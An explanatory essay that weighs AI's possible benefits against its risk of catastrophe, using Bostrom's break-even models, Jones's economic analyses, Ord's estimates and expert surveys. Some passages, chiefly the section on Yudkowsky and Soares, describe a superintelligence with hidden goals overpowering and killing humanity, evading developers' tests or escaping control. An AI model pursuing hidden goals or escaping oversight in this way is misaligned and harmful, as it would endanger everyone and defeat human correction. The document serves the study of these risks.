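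In the 2026 Metatrends newsletter *The Real Fear Isn't AI*, Peter Diamandis, founder of the XPRIZE innovation contests, asks "whether we can afford the danger of not having" AI. He cites a World Health Organization projection that the world will be about 11 million health workers short by 2030. He writes that AI already helps read eye scans and detect cancers, and that each year of delay therefore means deaths from conditions it could have caught. He thinks the people who urge caution mostly live near good hospitals and schools. He also says human institutions are responding too slowly to climate change, pandemics, and shortages of food and energy.

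### Three different claims

The fear of lacking AI combines claims about existing tools, AGI, and superintelligence, and each claim needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Withholding today's AI tools costs lives | Trials that compare patients who have a tool with similar patients who do not |
| Delaying AGI costs lives | Forecasts of how many deaths AGI would prevent, how soon, and how many it might cause |
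| Never building superintelligence leaves humanity in greater danger | Estimates of the risk from superintelligence, of the other risks over a long period, and of how much it would reduce them |

Someone can consistently accept the claim about today's tools and reject the claim about superintelligence. Aguirre, for example, wants more AI tools for doctors and scientists but no superintelligence. Diamandis moves from eye scans to the survival of civilisation within a few paragraphs, so a reader who agrees about the scans may feel obliged to agree with the rest.

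Andreessen's worry about China is different because it concerns lacking AI while a rival has it. This gives a country reason not to stop developing AI unless others do too. It doesn't count against a ban that every country kept, though it suggests that such a ban would be hard to negotiate.

### Deaths that existing AI could prevent

A well-known slogan for the claim about today's tools is that the absence of AI is already killing people. Etzioni (2017) said in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, a lecture he gave while running the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, that Eric Horvitz "likes to say" this. Horvitz's own statements from the time are more specific. In his 2015 article with Dietterich in Communications of the ACM, he wrote only that existing technology could save many thousands of lives.

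Horvitz (2016) told a US Senate committee, in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that two studies had estimated deaths from preventable errors in American hospitals at more than 250,000 and more than 400,000 a year. He thought AI systems that detected anomalies and reminded doctors of good practice could save tens of thousands of these patients. He also said that road accidents killed 1.2 million people a year worldwide, and that automatic warnings and braking could cut serious injuries in rear-end collisions by nearly half.

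The hospital figures are probably much too high. They extrapolate from a small number of deaths to the whole country, and it is hard to tell whether a very ill patient would have survived without the error. A 2020 review by Rodwin and colleagues estimated about 22,000 preventable deaths a year in American hospitals. If that is right, AI could not save tens of thousands of patients a year even if it caught nearly every error.

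A large number of preventable deaths also does not prove that AI would prevent them. For example, Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate that 300,000 Americans die of sudden cardiac death each year, and that doctors could save many of them with implanted defibrillators if they knew who was at high risk. Only a trial can establish whether AI can identify those people well enough.

A trial in Taiwan tested a similar idea, using a program that read the electrical activity of patients' hearts and warned doctors when it predicted a high risk of death. Nature Medicine published the trial, which included 39 doctors and 15,965 patients, in 2024. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without them, a difference of about seven deaths per thousand patients. The true effect could be very small, since the 95% confidence interval for the relative reduction in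 the death rate ran from 1% to 30%, but the trial is direct evidence that some patients die for lack of an AI tool.

Other tools have failed, such as the sepsis program that missed about two-thirds of cases, so the slogan is true of some tools and false of others. It also leaves out the treatment a patient needs after diagnosis. Diamandis imagines a mother in Lagos whose child has an undiagnosed heart defect. AI might find the defect, but the child would still need a surgeon.

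Etzioni and Horvitz both made this point while also supporting precautions. Etzioni wanted every AI system to have an "impregnable 'Off' switch" and wanted regulation of how people use AI, but not of AI research. Horvitz and Dietterich urged researchers to study how AI might escape control.

Even a hundred trials as successful as the one in Taiwan would not show that humanity needs superintelligence. The heart program is a narrow system, and hospitals could keep using it if nobody trained a more powerful general model. Its success does not indicate whether engineers could control a superintelligence, or whether one would prevent a war. A policy that delayed AGI would lead to these patients' deaths only if it also blocked narrow tools, as a ban on the computing infrastructure for advanced AI might.

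### What a delay would cost

Bostrom starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. The table below gives approximate numbers for some causes. The figures for heart disease, cancer and lung disease are World Health Organization estimates for 2021, and the figure for road accidents comes from Horvitz's testimony.

| Cause | Deaths a day | How AI might reduce them |
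|---|---|---|
| Heart disease and stroke | 52,000 | Finding people at high risk; better drugs |
| Cancer | 27,000 | Earlier detection; new treatments |
| Chronic lung disease | 11,000 | New drugs, though cleaner air and less smoking would also help |
| Road accidents | 3,300 | Automatic braking and self-driving cars |
| Tuberculosis | About 3,000 | Faster diagnosis, though doctors already have a cure |

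AI could plausibly affect most of these deaths, but curing one disease saves fewer years of life than the table suggests. Most people who die of heart disease or cancer are old, and someone who survives a heart attack at 80 may die of cancer at 83. Demographers have estimated that eliminating all cancers would raise life expectancy in a rich country by only about three years. Medicine would have to slow or reverse ageing to delay most of the 170,000 daily deaths by much. Bostrom expects superintelligence to do this, but no trial has yet shown that any treatment can slow or reverse ageing in people.

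The harm from a delay depends heavily on that expectation. If AGI would eventually prevent 10% of deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 6 million additional deaths, because every benefit would arrive a year later, however long it took to reach patients. If AGI prevented only 1%, the figure would be about 600,000. Both figures are too high if people would have found the same cures soon afterwards without AGI.

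Delay can also save lives. With about 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves 8 million lives on average, more than the 6 million in the example. The claim that delay causes more deaths than it prevents therefore requires an estimate of what people would do with the extra time, as well as a forecast of the medical benefits.

### Whether AI would lower the total risk

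The claim about superintelligence concerns dangers to all of humanity. Some of these, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, are state risks. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, or ARCHES (2020), suggests that safe and powerful AI could automate many of the measures that prevent such catastrophes. Bostrom adds that it could help countries avoid wars and advise them on the likely effects of major decisions.

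AI would lower the total risk only if it removed more danger than it added. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each of several dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He warned that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI that is not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
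| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers created by people | 1 in 30 |
| Other foreseen dangers created by people | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural dangers together | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

The figure for nuclear war is low because Ord thought humanity would probably survive even a very large one and recover. If the dangers are independent, the combined risk from all of them except AI is about 8.7%.

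Let a be the risk from AI, b the combined risk from everything else, and f the share of those other risks that AI would remove if it did not itself cause a catastrophe. If AI arrived at the start of the century, it would make survival more likely when

(1 − a) × [1 − (1 − f) × b] > 1 − b

With b at 8.7%, this gives the following results.

| Risk from AI | Share of other risks it must remove |
|---|---|
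| 1% | 11% |
| 3% | 32% |
| 5% | 55% |
| 8% | 91% |
| 10% (Ord's estimate) | Impossible; removing all of them would not be enough |

AI can therefore be the largest single risk and still make humanity safer. If the risk from AI were 5%, AI would be more dangerous than engineered pandemics, but it would lower the total risk if it removed slightly more than half of the other risks. AI cannot lower the total if it is more dangerous than all the other risks combined, as it is in Ord's table.

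Even 10% may be too low for a decision about whether to build superintelligence. In a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Ord explained that he saw about a 50% chance that people would build AI more intelligent than humanity this century, and about a 20% chance of catastrophe if they did. The 20% is the relevant figure for this decision, because the 10% also counts the chance that no one builds such AI.

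Two other points favour AI. Ord was describing the future he expected, which included some chance of help from AI, so a world that refused AI might face a risk of more than 8.7% from the other dangers. A hundred years is also a short time in the life of a species. If the other risks stayed at 8.7% a century, they would add up to 10% after about 116 years and to 20% after about 245 years. Beyond that point, a superintelligence that carried a 20% risk once and then removed every other danger would improve humanity's chances. But this assumes that people could not reduce those dangers in other ways, such as with better vaccines, or build a safer superintelligence later.

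In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote *The Precipice* and that the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he described some developments that raised the risk and others that lowered it.

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He then explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not expect AI to cause extinction and had meant only that the three dangers were similar. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* describes an older survey of the most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly,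 but "badly" included outcomes far milder than extinction.

The order in which technologies are developed may matter too. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers building superintelligence before other dangerous technologies, such as advanced synthetic biology, so that it can help people handle them. The main drawback is that hurrying leaves less time to learn how to align superintelligence, which could cancel the benefit or increase the total risk.

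### Growing out of danger

Ord's table gives a single figure for each danger over a century, but the danger may change as technology advances. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) modelled what would happen if all technology advanced faster in *Existential Risk and Growth*. Aschenbrenner had earlier summarised his view in *The Risks of Stagnation*, an article about the paper's first version: "it is stagnation that is risky".

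Their model begins with the hazard rate, the chance per year that human activity causes an existential catastrophe. If the rate stays at 0.1%, humanity has about a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years and a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for 10,000. Any constant rate above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually. Humanity can have a long future only if the rate falls towards zero fast enough, but a world that stopped developing technology would keep the rate it had.

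Now suppose that the world has to pass through a dangerous stage, with engineered germs but no good defences against them, and that the hazard rate during this stage is 0.2% a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 9.5%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the risk is about 4.9%. In symbols, the accumulated danger is

X = ∫ [δ(A) / v(A)] dA

where A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the hazard rate at that level and v(A) is the speed at which the world passes through it. The chance of survival is e^(−X), so a higher speed makes survival more likely.

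This part of the model assumes that society will eventually become safe, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue could happen as it grows richer. Rich people gain less from an extra dollar than poor people do and have more to lose by dying, so a richer society will give up more of its income for safety. The hazard rate may therefore rise at first and later fall, as some kinds of pollution have done in countries that grew rich. In the model, catastrophe is certain unless each doubling of consumption adds less to people's wellbeing than the doubling before, because otherwise the hazard rate never falls fast enough.

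Their example assumes a present hazard rate of 0.1% a year that starts to fall after about 25 years, which gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ahead by ten years of progress raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, because it skips roughly 1.1% of accumulated risk. The jump would make survival less likely if the technology behind it carried a one-time risk of more than about 1.1%, and Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is about nine times that threshold.

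A one-time risk of this kind is a transition risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that speed has an ambiguous effect on such risks. If each new invention carries a fixed risk, reaching it sooner does not change that risk. If running many risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another, going faster increases the risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes their revised paper as saying that the growth rate that minimizes total risk may be limited, but is above zero as long as any state risk exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that this rate may easily be high. Their result is a good argument against stopping all technology forever, but a much weaker one for building a particular technology as fast as possible.

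In the model, every technology also speeds up equally, including vaccines and other defences, but advanced AI might speed up attacks first. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which technology becomes more dangerous while safety measures improve on their own fixed schedule. In that case, faster growth can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero.

Their result about wealth assumes that governments respond sensibly to danger. A participant in an online discussion of the first version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) assumes that advanced AI does nothing to reduce existential risks, and in its model faster growth increases the yearly chance of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy could reverse their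 conclusion. They also note that growth makes people safer in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner, so their work does not support Andreessen's opposition to heavy regulation of AI.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which focuses mainly on engineered diseases, estimates about a 6% chance that faster science in general makes the danger worse. This is the product of three guesses: a 25% chance that experts who expect a dangerous period are right, a 50% chance that faster science could still affect when it begins, and a 50% chance that faster science could not also end it sooner. The figures would probably be less favourable for research on superintelligence, where the technology that might end the danger is also the main source of it.

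Slowing AI development makes it safer only if researchers use the extra time to make the models safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of operating existing models from the danger of training stronger ones. Slower development means that developers operate risky models for more months before they reach any given level of ability, and the danger of each advance stays the same.

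### A rescuer that nobody controls

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence would not rescue anyone. They say that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system behaves as its developers want, but nobody can read the system's goals from those numbers. Those goals might only loosely match what the system was trained to do. Evolution, for instance, favoured people who sought energy-rich food and had many children, yet their descendants drink diet soda and use contraception.

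Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would have little reason to keep people alive and could easily defeat them. Its makers could not learn from the mistake, because people would not survive the first serious failure. If they are right, a system with the power to cure every disease and prevent every war would use that power for its own purposes. In terms of Ord's table, they put the risk from AI near 100%, so the amount of other risk that AI could remove no longer matters.

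Their comparison with evolution is a stronger basis for a warning than for near certainty. No one examined or corrected people's motives as they evolved, whereas developers can test a model and retrain it thousands of times. But developers can't correct a hidden goal that their tests miss, and in 2026 METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk from misalignment.

Bostrom replies that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". This is a useful reminder that refusing AI does not save the people now alive from ageing and disease, but it does not show that anyone could control a superintelligence. Someone who thinks success is almost impossible will see no reason to trade the decades people have left for such a small chance. How likely success must be to justify the trade depends on the break-even risk.

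Yudkowsky and Soares also use "everyone dies" differently from Bostrom. They mean that humanity ends, whereas he means that each person now alive will die, as earlier generations did, and children and grandchildren will carry on. On the person-affecting view that Bostrom adopts in his paper, the two outcomes differ mainly in how soon people die, but on the impersonal view, extinction is far worse.

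The two sides disagree more about when to build superintelligence than about whether to build it. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a ban with no end date, but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They would wait a very long time first, and perhaps enlist people genetically engineered for extraordinary intelligence to help. They may therefore accept that humanity would be worse off if it never built superintelligence. However, someone who is 70 today would miss the benefits under a fifty-year ban, just as they would under a permanent one.

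## How large a risk of catastrophe would the benefits justify?

The break-even risk is the probability of catastrophe at which using AI and forgoing it have equal expected value. If the real risk is lower, using AI has the higher expected value. In the best-known models, the break-even risk ranges from about 2% to 97%. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how much longer people would live with AI and about the value of extra years and extra wealth.

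These models treat the decision as a single choice between using AI and never using it. People could also wait for AI to become safer. Bostrom finds that waiting is often better than either option, though usually only if the wait is short.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is like heart surgery for a patient who will probably die within months without it but could gain many years of better health from it. Such a patient can sensibly accept a risk that a healthy person should refuse. Some critics have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, but Bostrom rejects this comparison because a roulette player could put down the gun and go on living.

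Bostrom's simplest model puts numbers on this. He assumes that without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. This is roughly the difference between life expectancy at birth (about 73) and the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07%, the level for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. People would then live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

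(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The break-even risk is therefore about 97%. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%, which is still twice the risk of one round of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers.

Bostrom's general formula also covers the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly chances of death without and with superintelligence, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life in each case. If life became twice as good, in addition to 20 years longer, the break-even risk would rise from 33% to 67%.

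The comparison with surgery has some weaknesses. A surgeon can tell the patient how many earlier patients survived the operation, but nobody has launched a superintelligence before. The patient also decides only for himself, and his children live on if he dies, whereas a superintelligence could kill everyone.

### What a very long life is worth

The 97% figure depends on 1,400 years being worth 35 times as much as 40 years. Bostrom doubts that most people value years this way. He points out that few would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them on tails, even with a small bonus. If every year counted equally, the coin flip would be a fair bet and the bonus would make it a good one.

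Health economists typically find that the value people place on a life is proportional to its length raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. Bostrom uses 0.74 in his more detailed models. At that power, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times, and the break-even risk falls only to 93%. These studies were about ordinary lifespans, however, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds for lives of many centuries.

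People may also care less about the distant future. If they discount each year by 3%, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, a year of life a century from now counts about 5% as much as a year now. The table applies both adjustments to the single choice.

| How people value future years | Break-even risk if they can expect 1,400 years | Break-even risk if they can expect 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 33% |
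| Longer lives add proportionally less | 93% | 26% |
| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 44% | 15% |
| Both adjustments | 35% | 11% |

Discounting makes much more difference than the diminishing value of long lives, because it removes most of the value of the later centuries. But if life with superintelligence were also twice as good, the figures in the last row would rise to 61% and 47%. So someone who doesn't care about living for centuries might still accept a large risk for a much better life.

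A more radical objection is that a life can be complete. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70, but living much longer brings little further benefit. Superintelligence would then be worth less, and a failed launch would mainly harm the young. Bostrom replies that people confuse age with the things that now come with it, such as pain, loneliness and the loss of friends. Extra years might be well worth having if people stayed healthy and their families and friends lived on too.

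He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Those who were still alive a year later would give up even less. The relatives and others who answered for the patients underestimated how much they wanted to live, so the study is good evidence that old people value their lives more than others suppose. But it is weak evidence on whether someone's nine-hundredth year would be worth as much as their ninetieth.

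### Whether superintelligence would end ageing

Bostrom calls the estimate of 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also reduce deaths from accidents, infections and suicide, and because he leaves out more exotic possibilities, such as copying minds into computers. But the estimate assumes that a successful launch would lead to treatments that stop or reverse ageing, and such treatments are still unproven in people.

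Forecasters expect much less from rapid AI progress than Bostrom assumes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that they associated it with a ten-year jump in life expectancy. If people could expect 50 more years instead of 40, the break-even risk in Bostrom's simplest model would be 20%. The forecasters may have been considering a shorter period or a less capable AI than Bostrom was, so their answer doesn't refute his assumption.

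Even a small chance of rejuvenation greatly raises the break-even risk when every year of life counts equally. Suppose a successful launch has a 10% chance of giving people 1,400 years and a 90% chance of giving them 50. The average is 185 years, so the break-even risk is 78%. If the value of a life grows less than proportionally with its length, as in Bostrom's detailed models, the break-even risk is about 59%. In both cases, most of the expected benefit comes from the unlikely 1,400-year outcome.

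The calculation also assumes that people could not get the same treatments without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine and narrow AI would eventually give people now alive an average of 700 more years, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 50%. If they would give people the full 1,400 years, the break-even risk would be zero. Bostrom accepts that other research could produce a breakthrough against ageing, which would make a much longer wait for superintelligence worthwhile. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still decades away.

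### When the benefit is wealth

Many people expect AI to make them richer rather than nearly immortal. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones examined how much risk greater wealth could justify.

In his first model, AI increases consumption (what people can buy and use) by a fraction g each year, and each year it has a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). If u(c) is the wellbeing that a person gets from consumption c, expected wellbeing is proportional to

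e^(−δT) × u(c)

Running AI for slightly longer increases wellbeing by g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the benefit of a little more consumption. It also puts all of u(c) at risk with probability δ. The best time to stop is when the gain and the expected loss are equal:

u(c) / [c × u′(c)] = g/δ

Official estimates in the United States imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000. Jones puts consumption at about $40,000 per person per year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. In his model, AI is worth running until that figure rises to g/δ, the growth rate with AI divided by the annual risk that it causes human extinction.

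Suppose AI produces 10% growth a year, about five times the usual American rate, with a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is then 10, and AI is worth running until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. Consumption then has to increase 55-fold to reach that point, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

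If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is worth more than that, so in this model people should stop using AI at once. The model's best length of time to run AI falls steadily from 40 years to none as the yearly risk rises from 1% to about 1.7%. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely, and Jones made up both the 1% and the 2% as illustrations.

The result also changes sharply if the value of extra wealth falls faster as people get richer. Economists describe this with a risk-aversion parameter, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When the parameter is 2, each doubling of income adds half as much wellbeing as the doubling before. With a 1% yearly risk, it is then best to run AI for only about four and a half years, which increases consumption by 57% and carries a total extinction risk of about 4%. When the parameter is 3, both the time and the risk are roughly half as large.

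Jones prefers values above 1 for the coefficient of relative risk aversion, as do many macroeconomists. At 1 or below, wellbeing rises without limit as wealth grows, so people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth. He finds this conclusion unappealing. It is hard to see what a person could buy with infinite wealth that would justify such a gamble.

### Why longer life changes the answer more

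Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's, because people run the risk only once, when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and each person has a 1% chance of dying each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the chance of dying may also fall by half.

The break-even risk is 1 minus the ratio of the future's value without AI to its value with successful AI. The table shows the results when the risk-aversion parameter is 2. The row for ten extra years applies Jones's formula to the life expectancy that forecasters associated with rapid AI progress.

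| What happens | Value of the future, in years of present consumption | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 325 | – |
| AI brings 10% growth | 342 | 4.9% |
| AI brings infinite wealth | 350 | 7.1% |
| AI brings 10% growth and ten more years of life | 358 | About 9% |
| AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality | 458 | 29% |
| AI brings infinite wealth and halves mortality | 467 | 30% |

Infinite wealth adds surprisingly little, because people who are already rich soon run out of ways to benefit from more money. A longer life has no such limit in the model, because each extra year is another year in which to enjoy that wealth. As Jones puts it, deaths from disease and deaths from an AI catastrophe are in the same units, so they can be compared directly. Halving a yearly 1% chance of death lowers a person's chance of dying within ten years from about 9.5% to 4.9%. That reduction alone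 offsets a one-time risk of more than 4%, and the benefit keeps growing after ten years.

The same pattern appears when the parameter is 3. The break-even risk is only 1.9% for faster growth alone but 26.5% if AI also halves mortality. With almost logarithmic utility, the two figures are 35% and 57%. People who disagree about the value of wealth can therefore still agree that halving mortality would justify a risk of at least 25%.

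That agreement depends on a very large medical benefit. Halving mortality would raise life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, far beyond anything medicine has achieved for adults. AI might well make people rich long before it doubled their lifespans, because new treatments would need long trials. Until then, people would have accepted the whole risk but received mainly wealth, the benefit that Jones finds is worth least.

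### Counting future generations

Jones finds that if AI only makes people richer, someone who cares more about future generations should accept less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from living. When he gave the future much more weight, the largest risk of extinction that infinite wealth would justify fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. If the future counted fully and had no end, that risk would fall to zero, since no finite increase in wellbeing could justify risking an infinite number of lives.

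But if AI also halved mortality, the same change raised the break-even risk from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too and their extra years would add up over many generations. Jones gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born every year, so doubling lifespans doubles the number of people alive at any time. Someone who adds up everyone's wellbeing would therefore accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to double lifespans.

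Both calculations rest on a weak assumption, that lifespans never improve without AI. This might be reasonable for the next few decades, but it is implausible over thousands of years, because people would have time to find the same treatments in other ways or build safer AI. If they succeeded within 200 years, adopting AI now would bring longer lives at most 200 years sooner, while putting all later generations at risk. The 91% figure is better evidence that long-run models are sensitive to such assumptions than that caring about the future justifies reckless speed.

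### Extinction and separate deaths

In Jones's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of people, because each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and that the break-even risks would be lower if they are right.

Bostrom's simplest model has the same feature. He notes that x, the chance of extinction, can also stand for the share of the population that dies. By his arithmetic, a 97% chance of extinction is no worse than a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would be horrified by the second option, yet in one way it is better than the first, because the survivors could have children and continue human civilisation.

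A defender could reply that killing most people to benefit the rest is a different kind of act from allowing a risky technology, and that it leaves a terrible inequality between the living and the dead. Those differences may explain why the killing seems so monstrous, but they don't make a 97% chance of extinction acceptable.

A small change to Bostrom's model shows how much this matters. Let H be the value that a typical person places on humanity's survival, measured in years of his or her own life. If humanity would otherwise survive, launching is worthwhile when

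(1 − x) × (1,400 + H) > 40 + H

Someone with 40 years left who would willingly die to save humanity has an H of at least 40.

| Value of humanity's survival (H) | Break-even risk if people can expect 1,400 years | Break-even risk if they can expect 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 97% | 33% |
| 40 years | 94% | 20% |
| 1,000 years | 57% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 years | 12% | 0.2% |

A moderate concern for humanity's future changes the acceptable risk little if superintelligence offers 1,400 years of life, but greatly if it offers only 60. On the impersonal view, H would be enormous, and the prospect of longer lives for people now alive would justify almost no risk. The case for AI would then depend on its reducing other dangers to humanity, as in the comparison with Ord's estimates.

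Bostrom concludes that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. He adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. He also cites his own earlier argument that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk. If his assumptions are right, launching would increase life expectancy at any risk below 97%, but he does not recommend taking such a risk.

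His model also treats immediate death as the worst result. An AI, or a dictator who controlled one, might instead keep people alive in misery. If that were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 49%. But Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction.

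### What researchers think the risk is

A break-even risk is useful only if people can compare it with an estimate of the actual risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey of AI experts from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute asked them to estimate the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people died within five years.

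The median expert saw a 10% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, and a 2% chance if AI remained only a capable assistant. Humanity could survive the loss of a tenth of its people, so the chance of extinction should be lower. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe of this size by 2100 but only a 3% chance of extinction.

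The research group AI Impacts, which has run the largest series of surveys, asked AI researchers in 2023 how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 researchers who received this version of the question gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus were less worried. In March 2026, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*, they put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points.

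| Who gave the estimate | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% (median) |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | The same | 2% (median) |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% (median), 16.2% (mean) |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | AI causes extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | About 3% |

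All these figures are below Bostrom's 33%, far below his 97%, and below the 29% break-even risk that Jones calculates if AI halves mortality. But if AI only makes people richer, Jones's break-even risk is 4.9%, which is almost exactly the researchers' median and less than a third of their mean.

The mean is arguably the better figure. Someone who trusts all the researchers equally should average their answers, because expected losses rise in proportion to the risk. If half of them said 1% and half said 31%, the sensible estimate would be 16%. The median doesn't reflect how large the highest answers are, although those answers account for much of the expected harm. By this reasoning, the 2023 survey is evidence against taking the risk for wealth alone, but not against taking it for a doubling of lifespan.

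The estimates are too weak to support much more than that. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts admits that researchers give inconsistent answers to similar questions worded differently, and that it doesn't know to what extent they had literal extinction in mind. Only 15% of the people it contacted took the survey. People who worry about AI could have been more likely to respond, but those who had thought little about the subject gave the same median of 5%, which suggests that activists did not produce the result. It also means many answers came from people who had hardly considered the question.

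How the question is asked may matter even more. AI Impacts describes an experiment in which people first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then answered as "1 in X" instead of a percentage. Their estimates of the risk of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that its own results are nearly that far off, because many researchers gave answers well above 5%. Even so, an estimate that can change so much with the wording is a poor guide to whether the real risk is above or below 4.9%.

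Even experts on AI disagree widely about the risk. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date. By contrast, *The Economics of p(doom)* lists the AI pioneer Yann LeCun at less than 0.01%. Few of the break-even risks in these models would change both Irving's and LeCun's minds.

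*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of AI experts, offers a partial explanation for their disagreement. Many of the experts were highly skilled in machine learning but knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. They also tended to fall into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people cannot control. They therefore disagree partly about what kind of thing advanced AI will be, and averaging their risk estimates cannot settle that question.

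AI models agree with one another far more than people do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models the question from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers add little evidence about the risk because the models learned from much the same human writing and so are not independent.

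### Paying to reduce the risk

People who disagree about whether the risk is worth taking can still agree to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much a country should spend on safety.

He begins with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the annual GDP per person of about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that amount would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year if the money removed the whole risk.

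Money would probably remove only part of the risk, so Jones's model limits what spending can achieve. In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years. Research could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best amount is still 8.3% of GDP a year.

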